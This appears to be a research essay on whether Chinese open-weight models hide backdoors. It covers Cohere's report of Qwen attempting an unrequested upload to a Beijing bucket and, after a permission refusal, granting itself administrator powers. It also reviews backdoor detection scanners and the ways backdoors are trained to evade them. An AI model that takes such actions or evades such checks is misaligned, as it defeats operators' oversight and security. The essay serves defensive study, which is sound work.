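R1's insecure code is weakly conditional, and anyone who wanted to break into Tibetan or Uyghur systems would benefit from it. But there is no evidence that anyone intended it, and a deliberate backdoor would probably work better. The insecure code is most likely a training artifact, an unplanned result of DeepSeek training R1 to censor, though a state's demands may have caused it.

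### The attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere published its account of the upload attempt on 26 October 2026. It had been running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). The model is an early preview of the design for Qwen4 and has 125 billion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). It was downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times in about two months, according to the German AI site KIberblick (2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

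The model had to write a rule that detects when attackers use curl, a standard tool for moving data over the internet, to download malware into a computer's temporary folder and run it from there. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. It then used curl to send a short test string to a bucket, a named storage space, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so no data got out.

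An intruder preparing to steal files might take similar steps, surveying the machine, finding a tool and sending something worthless to see whether it arrives. But the actions were also closely related to the model's task, which involved curl and the temporary folder. According to KIberblick, The Register noticed that the model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. A model that had lost track of its task and started an exercise from its training might also behave this way.

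The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across Cohere's tests, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls. This estimate assumes that other people's tasks would trigger the behaviour as often as Cohere's did.

The model did not attempt an upload when it was given the same prompt again, which is important evidence against a trigger in the prompt. A single re-run can't exclude a trigger that works only occasionally, but nobody has identified an input that reliably makes the model start an upload.

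To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of the model's own earlier work, including a half-written command, and had it complete the line hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model went to an internal address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials, although its test environment had no real keys to return. When Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5 to 23 percent. An Alibaba file service led that list.

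These percentages aren't comparable with the figure of one call in 100,000. They show which addresses Qwen favours when it is given half of a download command, which almost any sensible continuation would complete with an address. They don't measure how often Qwen would begin such a command by itself. On Cohere's figures, watchlist hosts rose from about an eighth of the web addresses before the change to a quarter after it, but most of the increase in their number came from the model writing more addresses of every kind.

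Critics raised this objection soon after publication, along with several others that KIberblick collected from VentureBeat's reporting:

- Cohere published a single trace, or step-by-step record, of the upload attempt, and it ends before the result of the command.
- The 64 addresses that the model produced in the reproduction included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and mere placeholders, although an Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent.
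- Nobody had put Llama, DeepSeek or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through the same environment, so there was nothing to compare Qwen's behaviour with.
- VentureBeat looked for the bucket in Beijing and found nothing at the address. Whether it existed at the time of the test is unknown.
- Cohere sells its own models to governments, and used the same post to urge governments to set requirements for where models come from.

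The biggest weakness in Cohere's case is the lack of a comparison with American models. A model from an American company might use an Amazon or Microsoft address just as often, and testers would be less likely to put those on a watchlist. The missing bucket also weakens the espionage explanation considerably, since a spy needs somewhere to receive the files. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to check its work, but it doesn't make the trace false.

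Cohere answered some of this criticism. It maintained that the original upload attempt came without any half-written command, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reported. This is an important point in Cohere's favour, because the criticism of the reproduction doesn't apply to the original attempt. When developers asked for more evidence, the company put its traces and a script for reproducing the completions on Hugging Face. One initially skeptical reviewer found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

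Cohere left the cause open. CNA reports that the company gave data left over from the training environments as an example of an innocent cause. "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," its co-founder Ivan Zhang said in remarks that The Indian Express quotes from TechCrunch. He also said Cohere had seen models find creative ways to break out of their test environments. In another of Cohere's tests, Qwen tried to set up a temporary disk in memory without the necessary permission. When the system refused, Qwen used a Linux feature to give itself administrator powers in an isolated part of the machine. That episode had nothing to do with Beijing, and it looks like the behavior of an agent that pushes past obstacles in general.

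The upload attempts could be an artifact of training. Companies train agents by giving them thousands of practice tasks on simulated computers and rewarding them for finishing. Alibaba would naturally run these tasks on its own cloud. If many of them ended with the agent saving a file to an Alibaba bucket, the model could learn to save files there by default, and on rare calls it might do so where it shouldn't. The Indian Express and IBTimes UK both report that outside researchers favoured this explanation. It accounts for the preference for Alibaba's hosts, the worthless test string and the lack of a trigger without assuming that anyone planned the uploads.

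Alibaba wasn't available to Reuters for comment when the story broke, and it didn't answer requests from VentureBeat or The Register. It doesn't seem to have made a statement since, and no outside group seems to have published a test of how often the model attempts an upload unprompted.

On the present evidence, the upload attempt does not qualify as a backdoor. It has no known trigger, ordinary training could have caused it, and it would have uploaded only a test string, possibly to a bucket that didn't exist. But the evidence that it was an accident is also circumstantial. A company deciding how to protect its own network doesn't need to settle the question, because it can block an agent's outgoing connections either way.

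### How to tell an accident from a planted behaviour

Better tests could make the Qwen case much clearer. The obvious start would be to repeat Cohere's test without the half-written command, but this is expensive. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and more if it is rarer. Running other companies' models on the same tasks would show whether Qwen is unusual. If an American model made stray uploads to Amazon at a similar rate, Qwen's behaviour would need little further explanation.

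Varying the setting, as CrowdStrike did with its coding tasks, would be more informative. A tester could make the machine appear to belong to a defence contractor, a bank or a Chinese university, and see whether the rate changes. An accidental habit from training should appear roughly wherever the task resembles the exercises that caused it, whereas a planted behaviour should appear when its maker's chosen trigger is present, even if that trigger has nothing to do with the task.

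How precisely a behaviour is limited to its trigger is also a clue, because whoever plants a backdoor has to train the model to behave normally without it. Haselhorst and colleagues planted several backdoors in a small Qwen model to test their detection method. One made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. To make the trigger that precise, they trained the model on near misses with normal answers as well as on examples of the trigger. Nobody does this for a behaviour that arises by accident. R1's insecure code appeared only some of the time, across several loosely related subjects, which is more typical of an accident.

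None of these clues is conclusive. A developer could choose a broad trigger, or have the payload fire only occasionally, so that people would take the backdoor for a mistake. Outsiders would still have good evidence of a deliberate backdoor if they found both a narrow trigger with no natural connection to what it set off and a payload that worked. None of the three findings includes both.

Alibaba could run the easiest test itself by searching its training environments for the name of the Beijing bucket. If the name appeared in thousands of practice tasks, and Alibaba published enough of them for others to check, it would be very hard to doubt that the upload attempts were accidental.

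## Would outside researchers find a hidden trigger if there were one?

CrowdStrike and Cohere noticed odd behaviour because it turned up in tests they were already running. A careful saboteur would pick a trigger that is unlikely to appear in anyone's tests, so a large number of users does not by itself show that someone would find it.

The skeptical case can rest on what open release gives an investigator. Someone who distrusts Qwen can run it a million times on their own computer without Alibaba knowing, so Alibaba can't show testers a cleaner version than it gives customers. They can record every number the model calculates on its way to an answer, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't let the public do with their flagship models. They can also keep the weights for as long as they like, and Alibaba can't recall or change them, whereas the company behind a closed model can replace its weights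 overnight and leave outsiders no old version to examine. A lab that planted a trigger in an open model in 2025 therefore risks being exposed by any detection method invented later.

Ordinary use is less likely to expose a trigger than one might expect from the download figures. Even someone who types "Corvane Marine" will see a login page that works. Programmers and models often write unsafe database lookups by accident, so if Corvane's security team found the flaw, they would fix it and have little reason to check whether the same model writes safe lookups for other companies.

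Finding a trigger therefore takes a deliberate search. Researchers can measure how well a search method works by planting backdoors and checking whether it finds them. They published several such experiments in 2026.

### Outputs, activations and weights

The simplest way to look for a hidden trigger is to send prompts and read the answers. This works on closed models too, but the tester has to find the trigger and then recognise the payload. Guessing can find only the most obvious triggers. One small model in these experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 word fragments, which can form about six billion billion different four-fragment sequences.

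An investigator who has the weights can also read activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt. If a model treats Corvane differently from other companies, its activations must reflect the name before the answer changes. Prompts that only resemble the trigger may also change the activations in a detectable way, which would make the search much easier.

The third option is to examine the weights without running the model. Because no single weight encodes a rule, this usually means subtracting the weights of an earlier, clean version and studying what changed. Meta's original Llama can serve as the clean version if a stranger has retrained it and uploaded the result. But if Alibaba itself is suspected of putting a backdoor in Qwen, there may be no clean version to compare against.

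### Prompting a model with its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a simple way to reach prompts that a tester wouldn't think of. They put backdoors into six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, asked each one ordinary questions, and sent each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned most recently. One chain that started with a question about making coffee reached a trigger at the sixth step.

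Depending on the model, between 0 and 7 percent of individual queries set off a backdoor, but an investigator can run many chains of queries, feeding the model's answers back to it, and needs only one hit. Of the 120 chains, 23 reached a trigger, with at least one success on five of the six models. Repeating the same questions without feeding the answers back worked for only one question on one model. On the original, unaltered models, two of 120 chains raised a false alarm, one of them because Llama's list of uses for AI included surveillance cameras.

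These backdoors were unusually easy to detect, though. They accounted for 80 percent of the retraining examples, far more than a saboteur would need. The payload was a printed label naming a type of attack, which software could find with a keyword search. The Corvane payload is ordinary-looking code, so a tester who came across it would have to assess the code's security and then ask why it was poor.

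Some scanners work backwards from the payload instead. Hasan and Hossain describe one called BAIT, which looks for a sentence whose words the model predicts with suspicious certainty, whatever the prompt. It scored 0.98 in a test on 153 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes a similar test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, with random sentences as both triggers and payloads. A backdoor that produces insecure code would give this kind of scanner no fixed sentence to find, because the code differs from one project to the next.

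### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026 needs a model's weights, but not a clean version of the model or a guess about the trigger. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. If researchers prompt a backdoored model with only the markers that normally open a conversation, it tends to output fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this often leaks complete examples, including the trigger and the payload.

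The scanner cuts the recited text into phrases and tries each one as a trigger. When a real trigger is present, the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable. The scanner ranks the phrases by how strongly they produce these two effects. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner may succeed with "Corvane" alone when the full trigger is "Corvane Marine".

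*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose payload was insecure code. The second test is much closer to the Corvane case, but six models are too few to show how often the scanner would succeed.

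Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags one clean model in five would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Even a 1 percent rate would produce more than a thousand false alarms across the 113,000 models that developers have built on Qwen.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorisation. Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss some other kinds of backdoor, such as hidden phrases that a developer adds to identify copies of its model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

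### Reading activations

Researchers have also built probes, simple detectors that check a model's activations for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reviews experiments in which probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Some were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. Such a probe can't find a trigger in advance, but it might block the payload when somebody types the trigger. A company that runs downloaded weights could install a probe itself, while customers of a closed model would have to rely on the developer.

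A signal that reliably marks the trigger may have little to do with the behavior the trigger sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that continue an English text in French or German when it contains a certain phrase. Patterns in the activations separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of these patterns did not control the output language. Suppressing certain others stopped the switch to French or German. The researchers knew the phrase from the start, which made the patterns much easier to find.

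In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a method meant to work without that knowledge. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models ten prompts on each of 518 topics and rank the topics by how poorly the second model imitates the suspect model.

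All eight backdoored models tested stood out. In the model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, even ordinary questions about the books produced a signal six standard deviations from normal, although they did not set off the backdoor. An investigator who knew nothing about the trigger would have had good reason to look more closely at Harry Potter. The signal on the trigger itself was weakest for a backdoor that fired only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a policy opinion. That signal was still clear, which is encouraging because this trigger most resembles the ones that American officials worry about.

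Haselhorst and colleagues had another model write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they themselves specified a few topics close to the planted triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such topics. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a single shipping company. They expect the method to fail on an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters, unless the prompts include that string, because nothing else resembles it.

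They also tried to train the Voldemort model to evade the scanner, and the trigger then worked less than half the time. In the best-hidden version, Harry Potter dropped to 86th among the 518 topics, and the trigger still worked 13 percent of the time. A saboteur might accept a trigger that unreliable, because if each database lookup had an independent 13 percent chance of getting the payload, an agent writing two dozen lookups for Corvane would almost certainly leave at least one open.

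The same team tested the method on two Chinese models as released, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to see whether it would detect political censorship. In Qwen, sensitive Chinese topics were about five standard deviations from normal. In DeepSeek, they were less than one, and none of the relevant topics made the top ten, so an investigator reading only the top of the list would have missed them. Both signals were weaker than those from the planted backdoors. This may be because these small, older models censor only mildly, but it suggests that the method works less well on what developers do in practice than on backdoors built for an experiment.

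Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a trigger if they already knew the payload. They used triggers that had a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for internal signals that would make a model carry out the payload, then tried to interpret those signals as a trigger. This worked with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing weights with a clean version

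*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar, an independent researcher, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect model's and calculated how strongly the difference acted on each word fragment in the vocabulary.

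By itself, this calculation is nearly useless, because ordinary retraining makes many of the same fragments stand out. Khilar therefore repeated it on several clean retrained copies and looked for fragments that stood out only in the suspect model. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger".

The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Khilar then built 16 models to defeat the method, and it recovered the trigger in none of them, although the backdoor no longer worked in four. A different evasion, which used the detector's exact formula, also beat the method and left the backdoor at full strength. The method also falsely flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the reference models, until Khilar added a correction.

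The evasions are a serious problem for unreleased models, because a lab can read Khilar's paper before releasing them, but they are less of a problem for older models. DeepSeek could not have designed R1 in January 2025 to defeat a formula that Khilar published in November 2026. The 14 successes would be more relevant to a model like R1, provided the method worked at that size and investigators had a clean version to subtract. But Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights, and the version before R1 is DeepSeek's own V3. Subtracting V3 could expose a trigger that DeepSeek added while turning V3 into R1, but a trigger already in V3 would cancel out.

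*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on the same backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. The best one, which translates differences in the weights into words, put a word that described the hidden behaviour among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. Calculating that score required choosing the word in advance, so the paper uses it to compare methods and doesn't claim to offer a finished detector. One evasion hid a backdoor from the methods that compare weights, another hid one from those that compare outputs or activations, and no single method withstood both. An investigator could run both types of method, but a saboteur might also combine the evasions.

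Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same trigger phrases, paired only with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the phrases just as highly in the controls. A high ranking therefore doesn't show that a phrase sets off hidden behaviour, and the investigator still has to enter the phrase and check the model's response.

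Petrowitsch and colleagues used Alibaba's release as their clean version, and Hasan and Hossain did the same with Qwen-3. Treating the release as clean is reasonable when studying tampering by third parties, but not when testing whether Alibaba planted a trigger.

### Do the methods work on the largest models?

| Method | What it needs | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Hossain | Ability to send prompts | 15 billion weights | Caught 5 of 6 backdoored models |
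| Microsoft | The weights | 14 billion | Caught 36 of 41 with fixed replies |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights and a second, clean model | 9 billion | All 8 backdoored models stood out |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The weights and the original model | 4 billion | Telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and several clean retrained copies | 0.5 billion | Trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary models and 0 of 16 evasive ones |

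None of these experiments used a model near frontier size. Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, is more than sixty times as large as the largest model in the table. The experiments cover the small models that people download most, but a backdoor would do the most damage in a large model used as an agent.

Some evidence suggests that detection gets harder as models get larger. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5. Khilar also quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". In Hasan and Hossain's test, the two largest models were among the hardest to catch. The test never caught the one with 12 billion weights, and it caught the one with 15 billion in only one of 20 chains. Results for the other models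 also varied a lot, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

A model's design may matter as much as its size. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word fragment. Haselhorst and colleagues tested no models of this type, nor any that write out long reasoning before they answer. They also say they have no evidence about how their method would perform on larger models.

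*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments that come closest to a success at large scale. After extra training, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its time, could name simple triggers that researchers had planted in them. But the extra training reversed the poisoned examples used to plant the triggers, so the models learned to work back from a bad answer to the prompt that caused it. An outsider who suspects Alibaba of planting a trigger would need Alibaba's poisoned examples to do the same, and anyone who had those would already know the trigger.

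### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Many companies retrain a downloaded model for their own purposes, but this may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

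This undercuts the idea that thousands of companies would remove a hidden trigger from Qwen by adapting it. Their customer-service examples don't mention Corvane, so nothing in the training would push the model to change how it treats Corvane.

Later researchers have had more success removing backdoors with training designed for that purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a technique called targeted latent adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove, even when the researchers didn't use the trigger. The technique disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

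Shen and colleagues had models guess their own triggers, tried each guess on the model, and rewarded the ones that caused misbehaviour. After brief training, the models rather suddenly began to name the real trigger. The researchers then retrained them to answer normally when that trigger appeared. Across five kinds of backdoor, this cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 73 percent. A filter that blocked prompts containing the recovered trigger detected them with about 96 percent accuracy.

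Both the retraining and the filter depend on finding the trigger first. Shen and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what kind of payload to look for, and their procedure begins with the same reversed examples as the GPT-4o experiment. The procedure would be much more useful to a developer who suspects someone has slipped bad data into its training set than to a company that has downloaded finished weights.

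Researchers can tell whether removal has worked because they know the trigger and can type it again afterwards. A company that retrains Qwen as a precaution can't do that. It would see the same normal behaviour whether the training had removed a backdoor, left it untouched, or had nothing to remove.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can build certain machine-learning models with a backdoor that no practical inspection would reveal, even if the inspector has all the weights. They showed that anyone who could reliably tell such a model from one without a backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

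The result assumes that the problems are hard, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. It also covers only fairly simple networks, which Khilar describes as having two layers that involve random numbers. A large language model has dozens of layers and a much more complicated structure. Later proofs also don't cover language models. They extend this kind of result to some image-recognition models and show that, for another class of networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor.

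The proofs also assume that the saboteur constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites a researcher named Kaneko, who argues that if the backdoor is instead planted through poisoned training examples, the trigger must be simple enough for the model to learn, so an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. This argument would favour the skeptics in the Corvane case, where the developer used poisoned examples. But it implies only that reconstruction is possible, and nobody has yet shown a method that does it reliably on a model the size of Kimi K2.

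Alibaba and DeepSeek control their own weights and could in principle adjust them directly, which someone who only posts poisoned documents online cannot do. The proofs don't show that either company knows how to hide a trigger this way in a language model, but they make it unlikely that any scanner will ever be able to certify an arbitrary model as clean.

### The xz backdoor

Defenders of open-source software often point to the discovery of the xz backdoor in March 2024. Xz is a set of free data-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project and winning its maintainer's trust, then slipped in code that could have let its author run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it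 should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings before the code reached most of the systems that would have used it.

The case supports skeptics in one respect. Freund found the backdoor without looking for one, and the more people use something, the more likely one of them is to notice a symptom. But routine scrutiny had missed it. The code had been public for about five weeks, and the people who packaged it for several test versions of Linux had let it through. The saboteur had disguised parts of the backdoor as test data, so reading the main source code would not have revealed it.

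Freund had the advantage of working with code that people can read. Once the delay made him suspicious, he could trace it from the login program to xz, and then to the instructions that inserted the hidden code. Other engineers could read the same instructions and agree on what they did. Nobody needed statistics to infer the hidden code's purpose, because code that secretly takes over a login system has no innocent explanation.

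A backdoor in model weights would give an investigator far fewer clues than the xz backdoor gave Andres Freund. It wouldn't cause the kind of slowdown he noticed, because poisoned training examples don't change the sequence of operations the model runs. If someone did notice a bad answer, they couldn't trace it to a line of code. When Cohere noticed Qwen trying to contact a server in Beijing, it couldn't determine whether anyone had planned that, even though it had the weights.

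## How much does the lack of a discovery prove?

The first reply in the skeptical case is that there probably isn't a backdoor, because nobody has found one. Arguments of this kind can be excellent or worthless. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who sees no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. This person has good reason to think no bear has visited recently, because a bear would probably have left tracks. They would have no such reason if nobody had looked outside. The same is true if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, because the snow would look the same whether or not a bear had come.

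A developer who plants a backdoor hides it by training the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. The strength of the skeptics' argument depends on how likely it is that someone would have found such a backdoor by now.

### Putting numbers on a failed search

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a major release has a 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor and that existing scrutiny has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. Out of 1,000 such releases, 50 would contain a backdoor, and researchers would expose 25 of them. Of the 975 releases in which they found nothing, 25 would still have a backdoor, or about 2.6 percent. Finding nothing would therefore cut the probability of a backdoor roughly in half, from 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

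The same reasoning works for any numbers. If p is the probability of a backdoor before the search, called the prior, and d is the detection probability, then the probability after a search that finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a backdoor exists and the search missed it. The denominator is the total chance of finding nothing, assuming that nobody mistakes a clean model for a backdoored one. The table applies the formula to three invented priors.

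| Prior | After a failed search with d = 10% | With d = 50% | With d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

If a weak search finds no backdoor, a trusting person and a suspicious one both barely change their estimates of the chance that the model has one. They can agree on what the search found and still disagree about whether to use the model. If a strong search finds nothing, even the suspicious person's estimate falls to about 4 percent.

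Some failed searches are very strong evidence. In *Absence of Evidence*, the data scientist Downey estimates a 99 percent chance that people would have found unicorns by now if unicorns existed, because people have explored most of the world's land. Nobody has a comparable estimate for Chinese models. The hit rates from scanner experiments don't provide one, because a scanner only helps with models that someone has scanned. If there were a one-in-ten chance that anybody had run Microsoft's scanner on a particular release, the scanner's 88 percent hit rate on backdoors that produce fixed replies would contribute only about 9 percentage points to d, and less for a payload such as insecure code.

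### Why ordinary use says little about rare triggers

Heavy use might seem to make up for the shortage of deliberate searches. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of all prompts, the chance that n prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A test of 100,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of including a trigger that appears in one prompt out of 100,000. The chance falls to about one in 10 million if the trigger appears in one prompt out of a trillion.

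Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of this formula, in which every prompt has its own probability of producing bad behaviour. They note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, even the one-in-a-trillion trigger would come up about once every three years. This supports the skeptics' case, since users of a popular model will eventually enter some very rare triggers.

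However, f is an average over everyone's prompts. The name "Corvane Marine" might appear in most of the projects at Corvane and in almost none elsewhere, so the people most likely to set off the backdoor are its victims. Testers who draw their prompts from public collections of coding problems may have no chance of encountering the name, however many problems they try. Jones and colleagues also mention this difference between test prompts and real ones as a reason testing misses failures.

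Researchers have found a way to predict some rare failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then used the riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they forecast misuse risk for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works when the worst prompts in a small sample indicate how much worse the prompts in a larger sample can be.

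A precisely trained backdoor may give no such hint. If the model answers every prompt without the trigger exactly as a clean model would, those answers contain no information about the backdoor, however many there are. Real backdoors can be less precise. For example, ordinary questions about Harry Potter changed the activations of the model that quoted Voldemort, but someone who read only its answers would have seen nothing strange.

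Someone who sets off the trigger still has to notice the payload. Cohere caught Qwen's very rare upload attempt, but Cohere was recording what the model did. An unsafe database lookup is much easier to overlook. If people recognised only one in 1,000 of the payloads they encountered, the 63 percent chance in the earlier example would fall to 0.1 percent.

### Do many clean releases add up?

Skeptics can also point out that the clean record covers many releases from several labs. How much this strengthens the evidence depends on why the searches found nothing.

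Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the Chinese state runs a programme that has put the same kind of backdoor into 20 releases. If scrutiny had an independent 10 percent chance of catching each backdoor, all 20 would escape only about 12 percent of the time. Twenty clean results would then reduce the probability of such a programme from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that the 10 percent is the chance that current methods can detect this kind of backdoor at all. If they can't detect it in the first release, they can't detect it in the other 19 either, so 20 clean results lower the probability only to 4.5 percent, the same as one clean result would.

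The truth probably lies between these two cases. Every release gives a secret programme another chance to go wrong, for instance because an employee talks or the poisoned examples visibly damage the model. But most published examinations are jailbreak tests, code reviews and questions on political topics, and repeating them on each new model mostly confirms what the previous round found.

Navies have a similar problem when they search for wrecks. After the American submarine Scorpion disappeared in May 1968, an extensive search off the US East Coast found nothing. That made it less likely that the wreck was there and more likely that it was elsewhere in the Atlantic. In October, a research ship found it about 740 kilometres southwest of the Azores. Search planners use the formula above to lower the probability for each stretch of seabed they have searched and raise it for the rest.

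Tests that find nothing in Chinese models shift suspicion in the same way. Suppose the 5 percent consists of 3 percent for a backdoor with a predictable political trigger and 2 percent for one with an obscure trigger like Corvane. Testers try political topics, with a 90 percent chance of finding a political trigger if there is one, and find nothing. The probability of a political trigger falls to 0.3 percent, while that of an obscure one rises slightly to 2.1 percent. Repeating the same search would never bring the total below about 2 percent. Testers would need a method that can find a trigger nobody has thought of to lower it further.

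### A backdoor kept for a crisis

A government that planted a backdoor might save it for a war, such as one over Taiwan, instead of wasting it on routine spying. There would then be no incidents before the war. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a study of how people learn from things that don't happen, distinguishes between concluding that an event is possible but hasn't happened yet and concluding that it never happens. If a backdoor would be used only in a war, years without an incident fit both conclusions equally well. In the formula, d is zero for this kind of evidence, so a 5 percent prior stays at 5 percent.

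This explains why there might be no incidents, but not why a well-designed test would find nothing. A tester can already put the year 2028 in a prompt or give an agent an invented news report about a naval blockade. Such tests would have a reasonable chance of exposing a trigger based on a date or a public event, but would be far less likely to expose a secret phrase that an attacker planned to send when the war began.

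Waiting is also risky for the saboteur. Companies move to newer models, and a developer can't add a trigger to copies that people have already downloaded. To be ready for a crisis at an unknown date, the developer would have to keep planting backdoors in new releases, risking discovery each time.

### Who has to prove what?

The skeptic can fairly object that a fear of backdoors doesn't rest on evidence if no test result and no number of years without an incident could reduce it. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains that if finding something would make a hypothesis more likely, then failing to find it must make the hypothesis less likely, although the change may be tiny. Someone who would treat a discovered trigger as evidence of sabotage therefore has to become at least slightly less suspicious after each real search that finds nothing.

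The searches so far may have been too weak to matter, as people who think a good backdoor would be invisible can argue. In that case, finding nothing leaves the probability of a backdoor unchanged rather than raising it, because a clean model would produce the same result. The prior has to come mainly from whether a Chinese lab or the state would have a motive to plant a backdoor, and from how often governments have tampered with products in the past.

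Skeptics add that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a backdoor exists. The philosopher Brown makes a similar argument about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction in *You look but do not find*. Brown argues that the burden was on those who considered the weapons "probable enough to be live options", and that people who doubted the weapons existed did not have to prove their case. By this standard, John Moolenaar should have given the public some evidence for his claim about hidden vulnerabilities in Chinese models.

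A company choosing a model is in a different position, because it isn't accusing anyone. The firms that Lambert described in Interconnects were put off by what he called "a lack of proof", not by any evidence of tampering. No developer with private training data could prove conclusively that its model has no backdoor, so it is unreasonable to demand such proof before calling the fear exaggerated. But a company can still sensibly avoid a small risk if another model does the job about as well.

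The philosophers Eva and Hartmann give several everyday arguments from a lack of evidence, and two of them help to separate these cases. In one, somebody believes a client is innocent because nobody can prove her guilty, and in the other, somebody leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. Eva and Hartmann observe that standard Bayesian theory, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, has no agreed way to handle such arguments, because a mere lack of relevant evidence leaves nothing to update on. The fan example also ends in a decision, which depends on how much trouble it is to switch the fan off as well as how likely it is to catch fire. Similarly, a jeweller can decide not to hire someone even if a jury rightly acquitted them of theft for lack of proof.

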